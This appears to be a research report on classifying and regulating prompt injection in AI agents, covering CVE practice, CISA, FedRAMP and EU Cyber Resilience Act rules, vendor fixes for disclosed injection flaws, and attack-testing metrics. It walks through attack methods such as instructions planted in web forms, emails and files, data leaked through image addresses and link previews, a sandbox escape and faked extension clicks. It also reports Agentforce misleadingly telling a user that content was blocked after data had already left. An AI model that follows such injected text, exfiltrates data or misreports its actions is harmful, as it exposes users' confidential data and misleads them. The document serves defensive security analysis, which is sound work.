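The same injected sentence can therefore be classified differently in different products. A researcher who uses it to make the email assistant write a misleading summary has influenced the output, but if the assistant sends out the price list, he has found a critical vulnerability. This approach emphasizes damage, which is what customers care about, but it also means that connecting a new tool can turn a minor problem into a critical one without any change in the model.

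Microsoft does not consider it a vulnerability when someone extracts a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. But one of the CVE cases MITRE uses to illustrate CWE-1427 involves an email analysis product that an attacker could force to reveal its system prompts. Whether a researcher gets a CVE number for this kind of finding could therefore depend on which supplier made the product.

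Microsoft's 2024 terms for its Copilot bounty required a researcher seeking a reward to report a critical or important flaw that Microsoft did not already know about, with steps that reproduced it on the latest version. These conditions rule out a report that only shows that Copilot can follow injected text, since Microsoft already knows that. They also make intermittent attacks harder to report. Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that testers accept probabilistic evidence and record the success rate and test conditions. This would give a supplier something to check even if the first attempt to reproduce an attack failed.

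Such reports are becoming more common. TianPan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) cites 2025 figures from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, showing a 540% rise in prompt injection findings and a 210% rise in validated reports of AI vulnerabilities. More programmes began to accept AI reports over the same period, so these figures do not show that products became less secure.

### The dispute over the class itself

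Suppliers have a good reason to call prompt injection in general a known limitation. A bug is usually a departure from what a program is supposed to do, and according to TianPan.co, a feature specified only as responding helpfully to users has no precise standard to depart from. A researcher may have found something the model has always done and nobody knows how to fix. If every such behaviour counted as a vulnerability, the CVE list would fill with entries that customers could not act on, and flaws with available patches would be harder to find. Security testers also distinguish a weakness from a successful attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues insist on a feasible path from the weakness to actual harm, and a model that follows a harmless instruction in a document does not provide one.

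The argument for calling the whole class of prompt injection a vulnerability starts from NIST's definition of a vulnerability as a condition that enables a threat event to occur. The definition does not require a patch to exist or the behaviour to be unintended. Counting only demonstrated attacks also makes a supplier's record look better than it is. For example, Microsoft could mark EchoLeak as fixed although Copilot still ran on a model that could follow injected text.

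Both arguments are sound, but they concern different things. A language model with no tools and no private data gives an attacker little to exploit, so it is reasonable to call its susceptibility to injection a weakness of the model. The company's email assistant combines that weakness with access to confidential documents and permission to send mail. That combination meets NIST's definition of a vulnerability, and the theft of the price list shows the path to harm that testers ask for. The vulnerability is in the assistant as the company has set it up, so it falls outside CVE records, which describe suppliers' products.

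### What a company would find on the lists

If the company counts a vulnerability as known once it has a CVE number, the rule works well for flaws like the one in GitLab. It also works for a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a software package for building agents. GCVE lists this flaw among 19 CVE records that cite CWE-1427. In versions before 0.8.0, prompt injection could bypass the step that asks for consent before an agent runs commands on a computer, and upgrading fixes that step.

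A search by category would give the company a misleading picture of the danger. *CWE-1427*, a page on the CVE-collecting site vuln.today, lists 17 flaws with an average score of 6.7. None is critical, and none appears in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. EchoLeak is missing because it is in a different category. One of the 17, a flaw in the installer for a building-control product, appears to have nothing to do with language models. It lets an attacker who already has high privileges make the installer load his file instead of the proper one.

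If the company instead treats any documented type of weakness as known, the rule covers its assistant too, since MITRE, OWASP and cyber agencies from five countries have all described prompt injection. The company would have to decide whether its safeguards are sufficient for its particular set of tools, and it could not determine that from a CVE record or published score.

Relying on CVE numbers also fails when a supplier runs the software itself. According to GCVE, Microsoft reserved a CVE number for EchoLeak on 9 April 2025 but published the record only in June, after installing the final fix on its servers. For the five months between Aim's demonstration and that fix, customers were using a product with a flaw that Microsoft later rated critical. A company that checked the CVE list daily would not have found the flaw there, so it could have kept using the product without breaking its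 zero-tolerance rule.

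## What do current rules require once a vulnerability is known?

A company that announces zero tolerance decides for itself which vulnerabilities count as known and how quickly it must deal with them. Governments have had to define both in writing. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets patching deadlines for federal agencies, and the FedRAMP programme sets rules for the cloud services that agencies use. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act governs the security of software and hardware that manufacturers sell.

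None of these rules applies to a private company merely because it uses an email assistant, but they show how officials define the terms in a zero-tolerance pledge and how much known vulnerability they will accept.

### Patching deadlines for US agencies

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. It is compulsory for civilian agencies of the federal executive branch, but it does not cover national security systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) directs agencies to concentrate on the areas of highest risk "rather than treating all vulnerabilities and systems equally". The deadline for fixing a flaw depends on four questions:

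- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, its list of flaws that attackers have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers can combine in sixteen ways, which lead to five outcomes, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software. If a flaw is in the KEV catalog and gives total control, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether attackers have broken in. The three-day deadline also applies, without that check, to some flaws outside the catalog, such as those that give total control of an exposed system through an automated attack. Most other KEV flaws get 14 days, and lower-risk combinations get 60.

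A flaw that meets none of the four criteria has no fixed deadline for repair. The agency can leave it until the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. An agency can therefore comply with the directive while running systems with known, unmitigated flaws.

An agency can get more time by taking a system off the public internet, but the deadline shortens as soon as the vulnerability is added to the KEV catalog.

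Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. The directive replaces BOD 19-02, a 2019 directive on internet-accessible systems, and BOD 22-01, under which CISA created the KEV catalog in 2021. Tenable reports that BOD 22-01 gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws in the catalog and six months to fix older ones, regardless of how exposed the system was.

Suppose an agency runs the email assistant on its own servers, and the software has a flaw with a CVE number that lets it display images from any outside address, which injected text can use to leak data. Tenable describes an exposed system as one with an IP address that outsiders can reach over the internet. The assistant has no such address, so it does not count as exposed, although any stranger can send it text by email. If CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack but would gain only partial control, the agency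 would have 60 days. If attackers then started using the flaw and CISA added it to the catalog, the deadline would probably fall to 14 days.

The agency can work out this deadline only because the flaw has a CVE number. For each CVE, CISA publishes its answers to three of the four questions, and the agency answers the fourth, about exposure. The model's general tendency to follow injected text has no CVE number, so the directive sets no deadline for dealing with it.

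The deadlines also depend on a remedy being available. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that CISA's guidance does not address vulnerabilities without a patch. CISA treats installing the available patch as the default and asks agencies to contact it if a specific patch would cause severe difficulty, but this exception applies only when a patch exists.

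### How much ordinary software gets patched

Organisations often leave known flaws unpatched even when attackers are using them. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by two CISA officials in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully remediated only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full resolution rose to 43 days.

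That median is about three times the 14 days that federal agencies had for newer KEV flaws. The comparison is rough, because Verizon's figures cover organisations in general, most of which had no legal deadline. Agencies had to report their progress to CISA, but BOD 22-01 did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

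Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the new tiers should free up time for the most urgent patches by letting agencies postpone less urgent work. At one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". CISA's figures come from a single agency, so they are weak evidence against these doubts.

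Ordinary software is therefore also far from having zero known vulnerabilities, and CISA does not ask agencies to reach zero. More time and staff would reduce the backlog of unpatched vulnerabilities, but they would not stop an email assistant from being vulnerable to injected text.

### Mitigation and remediation in cloud services

Many AI agents run on a supplier's servers, where customers cannot install patches. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US government use, addresses this by placing duties on the supplier. Its new vulnerability rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to require them from June 2027 but brought the date forward to match CISA's directive. Suppliers that are not ready can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

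FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) distinguishes remediation, which removes a vulnerability, from partial and full mitigation. A fully mitigated vulnerability still exists, but with "negligible risk". A company that wants its zero-tolerance pledge to mean that only negligible risk may remain could use FedRAMP's term and promise at least full mitigation of every known vulnerability.

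The rules also cover far more than CVE records. FedRAMP acknowledges that its older guidance generally focused on CVE-type flaws and did not address other weaknesses. Under the new rules, even an out-of-date statement in a supplier's security documentation counts as a vulnerability. The rules do not mention prompt injection, but a supplier that knew outsiders could steer its agent would struggle to argue that this was not a weakness.

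FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires suppliers to decide whether each vulnerability is likely to be exploitable and whether it is "internet-reachable". A vulnerability is internet-reachable if data from the internet can trigger it, even when the vulnerable component has no internet connection of its own. FedRAMP's example is SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in the input to an application. The database may be on a private network, but the application passes the harmful input to it. A stranger's message reaches the email assistant in a similar way, so the assistant's flaw is internet-reachable under FedRAMP's rules, even though it did not count as publicly exposed under CISA's directive.

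The supplier then rates the potential impact on agencies from N1, for minimal effects, to N5, for debilitating effects on more than one agency. Suppose it hosts the email assistant for several agencies, and an attack could disrupt more than one of them. The rating would be N4. FedRAMP has four classes of certification, A to D, and sets different timeframes for them. For an N4 flaw that is both internet-reachable and likely to be exploitable, they are:

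| Certification class | Time to reduce the rating |
|---|---|
| A and B | 8 days |
| C | 4 days |
| D | 2 days |

The supplier can meet that timeframe without removing the flaw if partial mitigation lowers the rating. Withdrawing the assistant's permission to write to outside addresses might achieve this. A Class C supplier would then have 16 days from the original evaluation to get below N3, and 48 to get below N2. The rules set these timeframes as expectations that suppliers "SHOULD" meet. Suppliers in classes C and D should also treat such a flaw as a reportable incident until its rating falls to N3 or lower, even if nobody has attacked the service.

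A supplier could misapply FedRAMP's guidance on input filtering to prompt injection. FedRAMP notes that the simplest way to prevent exploitation is to filter or reject harmful input before the vulnerable component processes it. Once a supplier has done so, the vulnerability should no longer count as internet-reachable, and FedRAMP accepts that it may then not need full remediation. This makes sense when a filter can reliably recognise the harmful input, but filters for prompt injection miss some attacks, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak. A supplier that installed one and stopped counting the vulnerability as internet-reachable would be claiming more protection than it had.

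Under FedRAMP, a supplier "MUST" also classify a vulnerability as an "accepted vulnerability" if it has not fully mitigated or remediated it within 192 days of evaluating it, or does not expect to. The supplier has to report the vulnerability's current rating and explain why it accepted it, so that agencies can take it into account.

The assistant's susceptibility to prompt injection would probably fall into this category, because the supplier cannot eliminate it and would struggle to show that the risk was negligible. Agencies would then know about the weakness, but the supplier could keep running the service. The supplier would meet FedRAMP's reporting rule but not a pledge to allow only negligible risk.

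FedRAMP is stricter about flaws in the KEV catalog. Suppliers should remediate those by CISA's due dates, even after fully mitigating them, unless they have a valid technical reason not to. This is close to a rule that suppliers must remove every known vulnerability, but it covers only flaws that have CVE numbers and that attackers have already exploited.

### Selling products in the European Union

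The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closer to a zero-tolerance pledge than either set of US rules, because it requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition does not require a CVE number, and "susceptibility" quite accurately describes a model that follows injected text. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". None of the Act's 51 definitions covers "known". This matters little for prompt injection in general, since no supplier of AI agents could plausibly claim to be unaware of it.

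Suppose a supplier sells the email assistant as a program that customers install on their own computers. The model is known to be susceptible to prompt injection, and the assistant's access to documents and outgoing mail lets an attacker make practical use of that weakness. On a literal reading of the Act, the supplier could not sell this assistant in the EU from December 2027.

The Act leaves room for a less strict reading. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. The Act generally requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. According to Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, the European Commission states in its FAQ that some vulnerabilities cannot be exploited in practice. A published CVE record for a component therefore does not automatically prevent the product's launch.

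The Commission also published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding, but the authorities that supervise products are expected to use it to interpret the rules consistently. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, the Commission accepts that nobody can eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely. A manufacturer may sell a product once it has sufficiently addressed the residual risk.

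However, the legal standard determines what is sufficient, not the manufacturer's own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot address a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For the email assistant, that could mean selling a version that reads and drafts messages but cannot send them or load outside images. The model would still be susceptible to prompt injection, but a stranger would have far fewer ways to exploit that.

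That suggests a workable interpretation of the Act, in which a supplier may sell a product containing a susceptible model but must stop attackers from effectively using the susceptibility. This is similar to what FedRAMP calls full mitigation. Suppliers may also hope for an exemption. According to Orrick, a manufacturer whose product is by nature incompatible with a requirement can document the constraint, assess the risks and add compensating safeguards. The Commission discusses this approach for complex systems that are difficult to modify, but it is unclear whether authorities would accept it for AI agents. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions authoritatively.

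A manufacturer still has duties after the sale. It must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks they pose, for at least five years or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. It must also tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may create significant cybersecurity risks. The supplier of the email assistant would probably have to warn customers about letting it read mail from strangers, which is one of its main purposes.

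### Reporting attacks

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and they require a manufacturer to notify both a designated national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. For an exploited vulnerability, it has to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation;
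- a fuller notification within 72 hours, including any measures that users can take;
- a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available.

A manufacturer also has to inform affected users. Its final report is due within two weeks after a fix or mitigation becomes available. If a supplier responded to an attack on the email assistant by adding a filter, the two weeks would start then, even though the model could still follow injected text.

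Suppliers must report a vulnerability only when there is evidence of an attack, so the reporting rule covers much less than the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities. The European Union counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. Aim's demonstrations of EchoLeak would not have met that definition, because Aim was not a malicious actor. The theft of the price list would meet it, but the supplier might not find the evidence in the assistant's logs, which look normal.

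### Does the Act cover a hosted agent?

The example assumes an installed program, but customers use many agents through a website, and it is harder to say whether the Act covers those. According to Orrick, the European Commission's guidance says the Act covers software that customers download, install or otherwise receive to operate on their side. Software that runs remotely and that customers only access is usually outside the Act. The Commission's March draft had mentioned "remote access" alongside downloads as a way of making software available, which could have suggested a wider scope.

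Remote software can still be covered as part of another product if it meets three tests, which the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu lists from the guidance. The processing must happen at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the product's manufacturer must have developed the software or been responsible for its development. In the Act's example, a mobile app needs a database or programming interface provided by the manufacturer's own service, so the service is covered along with the app.

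The email assistant's position therefore depends on how the supplier delivers it:

- If customers use it only through a website, it is probably outside the Act.
- If they install an app that relies on the supplier's own servers, the Act probably covers both the app and the servers.
- If the app relies on a model that another company developed and hosts, that company's service may be outside the Act, but the app is still covered, and its supplier has to assess the app's risks.
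- If a company builds the assistant for its own staff and never supplies it to anyone else, it has not put a product on the market.

An attacker could send the same message to the assistant in all four cases. The cases are treated differently because the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to regulate products. According to the Act, a separate directive, (EU) 2022/2555, covers cloud services, including software that customers use online, when the provider is at least medium-sized. That directive concerns how organisations manage cybersecurity risk. A customer relying on the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities would therefore need to check whether the ban applied to the assistant.

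### What a supplier can patch

An injection attack on the email assistant usually depends on several weaknesses, and the rules treat them differently. Consider an attack that exploits the display of outside images, the permission to email strangers, and the model's willingness to follow text in a message:

| Weakness | CISA's directive | FedRAMP | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside images can carry data | The agency has a deadline if the flaw has a CVE number | The supplier can remediate it by blocking the images | The supplier must fix an exploitable flaw before sale, or without delay if it emerges later |
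| The assistant can email strangers | No deadline, because a customer's chosen settings have no CVE number | Withdrawing the permission can lower the impact rating | The supplier must provide secure default settings and limit the ways in |
| The model follows injected text | No deadline, because the general weakness has no CVE number | Probably an accepted vulnerability after 192 days | The supplier must prevent effective exploitation or change the product |

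All three sets of rules work reasonably well for the images that leak data. A supplier can write code that blocks the images, test it, and then distribute it or install it on its own servers. This is how Microsoft closed the channels that EchoLeak used.

The permission to send email is also easy to remove, and a customer may be able to do it without the supplier's help. Whether removing it counts as mitigation or remediation depends on how the company describes the vulnerability. If the company describes the vulnerability as the assistant being able to email company files to strangers, withdrawing the permission removes it, which is remediation. If the company describes it as the model following instructions in incoming mail, the same change only reduces the possible harm, which is mitigation. A company that lists permissions and channels but not the model could therefore report that it has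 remediated every vulnerability on its list.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must also address and remediate it. This duty is difficult to meet for prompt injection. If the email assistant's supplier uses another company's model in its product, it would have to tell that company that the model can follow injected text. The model's developer would already know this and have no update that removed the problem, so the supplier would have to contain it through the rest of the product.

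## What have vendors done when injection flaws were reported to them?

Vendors cannot patch a model's tendency to follow injected text, so when someone reports an attack, they change something around the model, such as a permission, a filter or the channel through which data left, and call that a fix. Security firms that sell protection for AI systems found all the flaws described here. These firms benefit from alarming results and choose which ones to publish, so the cases show what a fix can involve, but not how vendors usually respond.

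### Two leaks from Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work on a company's customer records. Many companies put a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites, and each entry becomes a sales lead in those records. In July 2025 the security firm Noma found that a stranger could enter instructions in the form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent followed the instructions, collected other customer data and put it in the web address of an externally hosted image.

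Noma reported a prompt injection flaw in Salesforce Agentforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and introduced its fix on 8 September, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. According to the same timeline, Salesforce does not say in advance when a fix will arrive. Noma published its findings on 25 September under the name ForcedLeak. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

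The attack had used an expired web domain that Salesforce's systems still trusted, so Salesforce secured the domain again. It also began to enforce Trusted URLs, a list of approved addresses, and blocked agents from sending output anywhere else. Administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, as TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains.

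In a statement quoted in Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce accurately said that its patches prevented agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, and it called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". A stranger could still enter instructions in the form, and Agentforce could still follow them. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed another injection through public forms in Agentforce and one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies issued patches, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026).

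On 24 September 2026, almost exactly a year after ForcedLeak became public, the security firm Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, which started from the same form and bypassed the first fix. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the Trusted URLs check misread certain web addresses and let them through. An attacker could then extract data through an image, as before, or through a link in the messaging service Slack, which automatically fetches a preview of each link. Agentforce might tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content even though the data had already been sent out.

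SalesBleed also included a problem that the first fix did not cover. Agentforce could reply in Slack discussions without asking the employee for confirmation or showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could therefore make the agent send phishing messages to a company's staff.

Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June 2026. It confirmed on 19 August that the address check had been repaired, on 20 August that Slack messages were labelled correctly, and on 21 September that all the fixes were in place. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) dates the first repair to 18 August.

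Agentforce now asks for confirmation by default before it takes risky actions in Slack. This is a sturdier fix than a better address check because it does not rely on software to recognise something hostile, though it does rely on employees to read what they approve. Injection remains possible. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) describes Trusted URLs as one layer of defence that does not prevent injection itself, and reports that SalesBleed has no CVE number and no known exploitation. A malicious lead stays in the database until someone deletes it, so an attack that fails once may work the next time an employee asks about that lead.

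### Claude for Chrome

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). According to Adversa AI, the research covered Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to other services, the poisoning of agents' memories, and browser extensions. The attack on Claude for Chrome shows most clearly how a vendor can close a report while the problem remains.

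Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets its model Claude act on websites where the user is logged in. In late April the security firm LayerX found that another extension, even one with no special permissions, could give Claude any instruction. The flaw, which LayerX called ClaudeBleed, arose because Anthropic's extension trusted anything that came from the claude.ai web page without checking which program had sent it. Anthropic released a patched version, 1.0.70, on 6 May, according to a repost on longform.social, but LayerX found this first fix incomplete.

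Anthropic responded in part by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a real improvement, since a hostile extension can no longer write Claude's instructions. But three of the nine tasks read the user's email, latest Google document and calendar. The patch also didn't change who could make requests, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*. Anthropic's extension failed to check that a person had clicked the button that starts a task, so another extension could fake the click.

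Another firm, Manifold Security, reported the faked click on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". Yet Anthropic marked that internal report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, and The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed this. By 14 July there was still no patch, CVE number or advisory. The Hacker News notes that outsiders could not tell whether "resolved" meant a fix was coming or Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

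In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold scored the flaw at 7.7 in that mode and 9.6 for users who had switched on "Act without asking". Manifold classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the fault was in the extension, and the attack worked with any Claude model the user selected. Manifold proposed a one-line change that would reject faked clicks. The difficulty of making models resist injection therefore does not explain why this flaw stayed open.

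Anthropic made its Claude in Chrome extension generally available to paying subscribers in late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). In September, Forever Security published a different method by which one extension could reach the AI features of five browser products, including Claude's. Google had already fixed the flaw in Chrome in January, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on 2 July. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that only the Chrome and Edge flaws received CVE numbers. The findings about Claude, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon come from Forever Security's own account.

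### A report that Anthropic declined

On the same day, Manifold had also reported to Anthropic that Claude's side panel would skip all permission checks if its internal address contained a particular setting. Anthropic closed this second report as "informative", a label for findings that need no fix. It argued that only the extension could add the setting, and that it did so only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

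Manifold accepted that an outsider had no direct way to add the setting, but was concerned that a later bug might provide one, which an attacker could combine with the faked click to read a user's accounts without approval. Anthropic's decision fits Allahbakhsh and colleagues' requirement of a feasible path to harm, since no such path existed in May. But the reasoning holds only for the version Anthropic assessed, so someone has to check it again whenever the extension changes.

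Anthropic is also dealing with one risky feature, Claude Dispatch, by retiring it. Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer, and Forever Security found that a browser extension could use it to run code there. Retiring Dispatch removes that route, but Weizman warns in *ThisBash Escape*, Forever Security's November 2026 account, that other Claude features still let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine by design.

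### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an agent that works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. The security firm PromptArmor found that hidden text in an uploaded file could make Rovo send the contents of both to an attacker. Rovo's tool for opening web pages would open any address the agent composed, including one with company data attached. The user saw suggested changes to his tasks but no sign of the theft.

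PromptArmor reported a data exfiltration flaw in Rovo to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further in more than two months despite several reminders. PromptArmor then published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. This is only PromptArmor's account, and a vendor can work on a repair without telling whoever reported the flaw, but customers remain unprotected until the repair is finished.

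Administrators could disable web search for the whole organisation, but the attack still worked because Rovo could open pages even with search off. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displayed external images in its answers, which gave an attacker a second way to extract data.

### The sequel to EchoLeak

Microsoft has had to repair Copilot repeatedly since EchoLeak. SearchLeak followed in June 2026. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that it could have let an attacker steal data after one click. In August the security firm Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws exploitable through malicious links and false entries in Copilot's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft patched the flaws on its own servers.

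On 3 December the team that had discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more ways to steal data with an email that the victim never opens. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as zero-click attacks, though the employee still has to ask Copilot an ordinary question, as with EchoLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data left and when Microsoft closed each route:

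- **Running code.** Copilot can run programs in an environment that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers got round that restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September.
- **Creating files.** Copilot could save a document containing a link with confidential data in it, and Microsoft's own background software then opened the link. Microsoft fixed this on 11 November.
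- **Displaying images.** Copilot could put data in an image address, which Microsoft's Bing service then passed to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.

The third route closely resembles EchoLeak, which also relied on a trusted Microsoft service to forward an image request. Microsoft's defences against injection didn't stop any of the three attacks. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells additional protection, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It knew of no affected customers.

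### One flaw or the whole class

A vendor can fix an injection flaw at different levels. It can block one misused address, as Salesforce did when it secured the expired domain. It can close a whole channel, such as by stopping an agent from displaying any outside image. Or it could stop the model from following injected text, in which case it would no longer matter which channels were open.

Vendors have often stopped at the first level even where they could have reached the second. Leaking data through an image is an old technique. The researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it against a Bing agent on 18 June 2023, according to Zenity, and it appears again in EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, SalesBleed, Rovo and ReLeak. Ravia, who led the EchoLeak research, described ForcedLeak as a variant of his team's attack, according to The Hacker News (2025). Blocking all outside images would remove images and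 link previews that employees find useful, which may be why vendors prefer lists of exceptions, which attackers then exploit.

Closing every image channel would not have prevented ReLeak's other two attacks, because Copilot had gained the ability to create files and run code. Each new ability needs its own restrictions, and a vendor may not learn that those restrictions are inadequate until someone reports an attack.

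### The time between report and fix

The time vendors took varied widely. Cato reported its three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the periods for ReLeak are given as ranges.

| Flaw | Time from report to fix | Public before a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | 42 days | No |
| SalesBleed: address check | 79 days | No |
| SalesBleed: all fixes | 112 days | No |
| ReLeak: running code | 28 to 50 days | No |
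| ReLeak: creating files | 83 to 105 days | No |
| ReLeak: displaying images | 87 to 109 days | No |
| Claude for Chrome: faked click | Still open after 54 days | Yes |
| Rovo | Still open after more than two months | Yes |

During these periods the vendor knew about a working attack on a product its customers were using. When the vendor hosts the agent, a fix protects all customers at once, but they cannot speed it up, and their data is at risk while they wait.

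The people who found ForcedLeak, SalesBleed and ReLeak did not publish the flaws until the vendor had finished fixing them. This keeps the method from attackers, but it also prevents customers from deciding whether to switch the agent off in the meantime. As with EchoLeak, a company could have used the product throughout without breaking a zero-tolerance rule. The CVE list was little help even on the day Cato published ReLeak, because two of the three records were still empty.

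Publishing a flaw early lets customers decide how to respond, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit it. Users of Claude for Chrome could turn off "Act without asking" and remove extensions they did not trust. Rovo's customers learned that the obvious setting would not protect them.

A company that rents its email assistant from a vendor also cannot count on hearing about a flaw in time to act, so it has to rely on the limits it set beforehand on what the assistant may read and where it may send data. It also has to test those limits. Rovo could still open web pages after its web search was switched off, though an administrator would have had good reason to think it couldn't.

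## How often do injections succeed against current agents, and what can a test prove?

If the company tested its email assistant by hiring people to send it 1,000 hostile messages, the result would depend heavily on what they tried to make the assistant do. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of coding tasks. The model never complied when the injected text asked for something unrelated to the task, but it complied on 56.6% of the tasks within three attempts when the text asked for a plausible but wrong answer. If all 1,000 messages failed, the security team would probably want to record prompt injection as mitigated, even though messages asking for something else might still work.

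### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Testers can also count scenarios, each of which combines a task, such as summarising an inbox, with an attacker's goal, such as obtaining the price list. They make several attempts at each scenario and count it as broken if any attempt succeeds.

The success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken can differ widely. If testers make ten attempts at each of 50 scenarios and 25 of the 500 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 5%. The attacker has broken half of the scenarios if every success falls in a different one, but only a tenth if five scenarios account for all 25 successes. A percentage therefore means little without the number of attempts. Researchers include that number in their notation, writing ASR@1 for the success rate of a single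 attempt and ASR@3 for the share of scenarios broken within three attempts.

Whether the attacks can change also matters. A fixed test set uses the same attacks on every model, so it is easy to rerun and allows a fair comparison. In an adaptive attack, the tester revises the attack based on how the system responds, as a determined criminal would. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind evaluated its defences against non-adaptive attacks separately from adaptive ones. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method from a study of 14 models that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time, which makes it easier to tell why an attack worked.

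Finally, testers have to decide what counts as success. Gong and colleagues count an attack on an agent's tools as successful if the agent calls the right tool with the right key details. That doesn't show that a payment went through or a file was deleted. Other tests check the simulated bank or mailbox afterwards.

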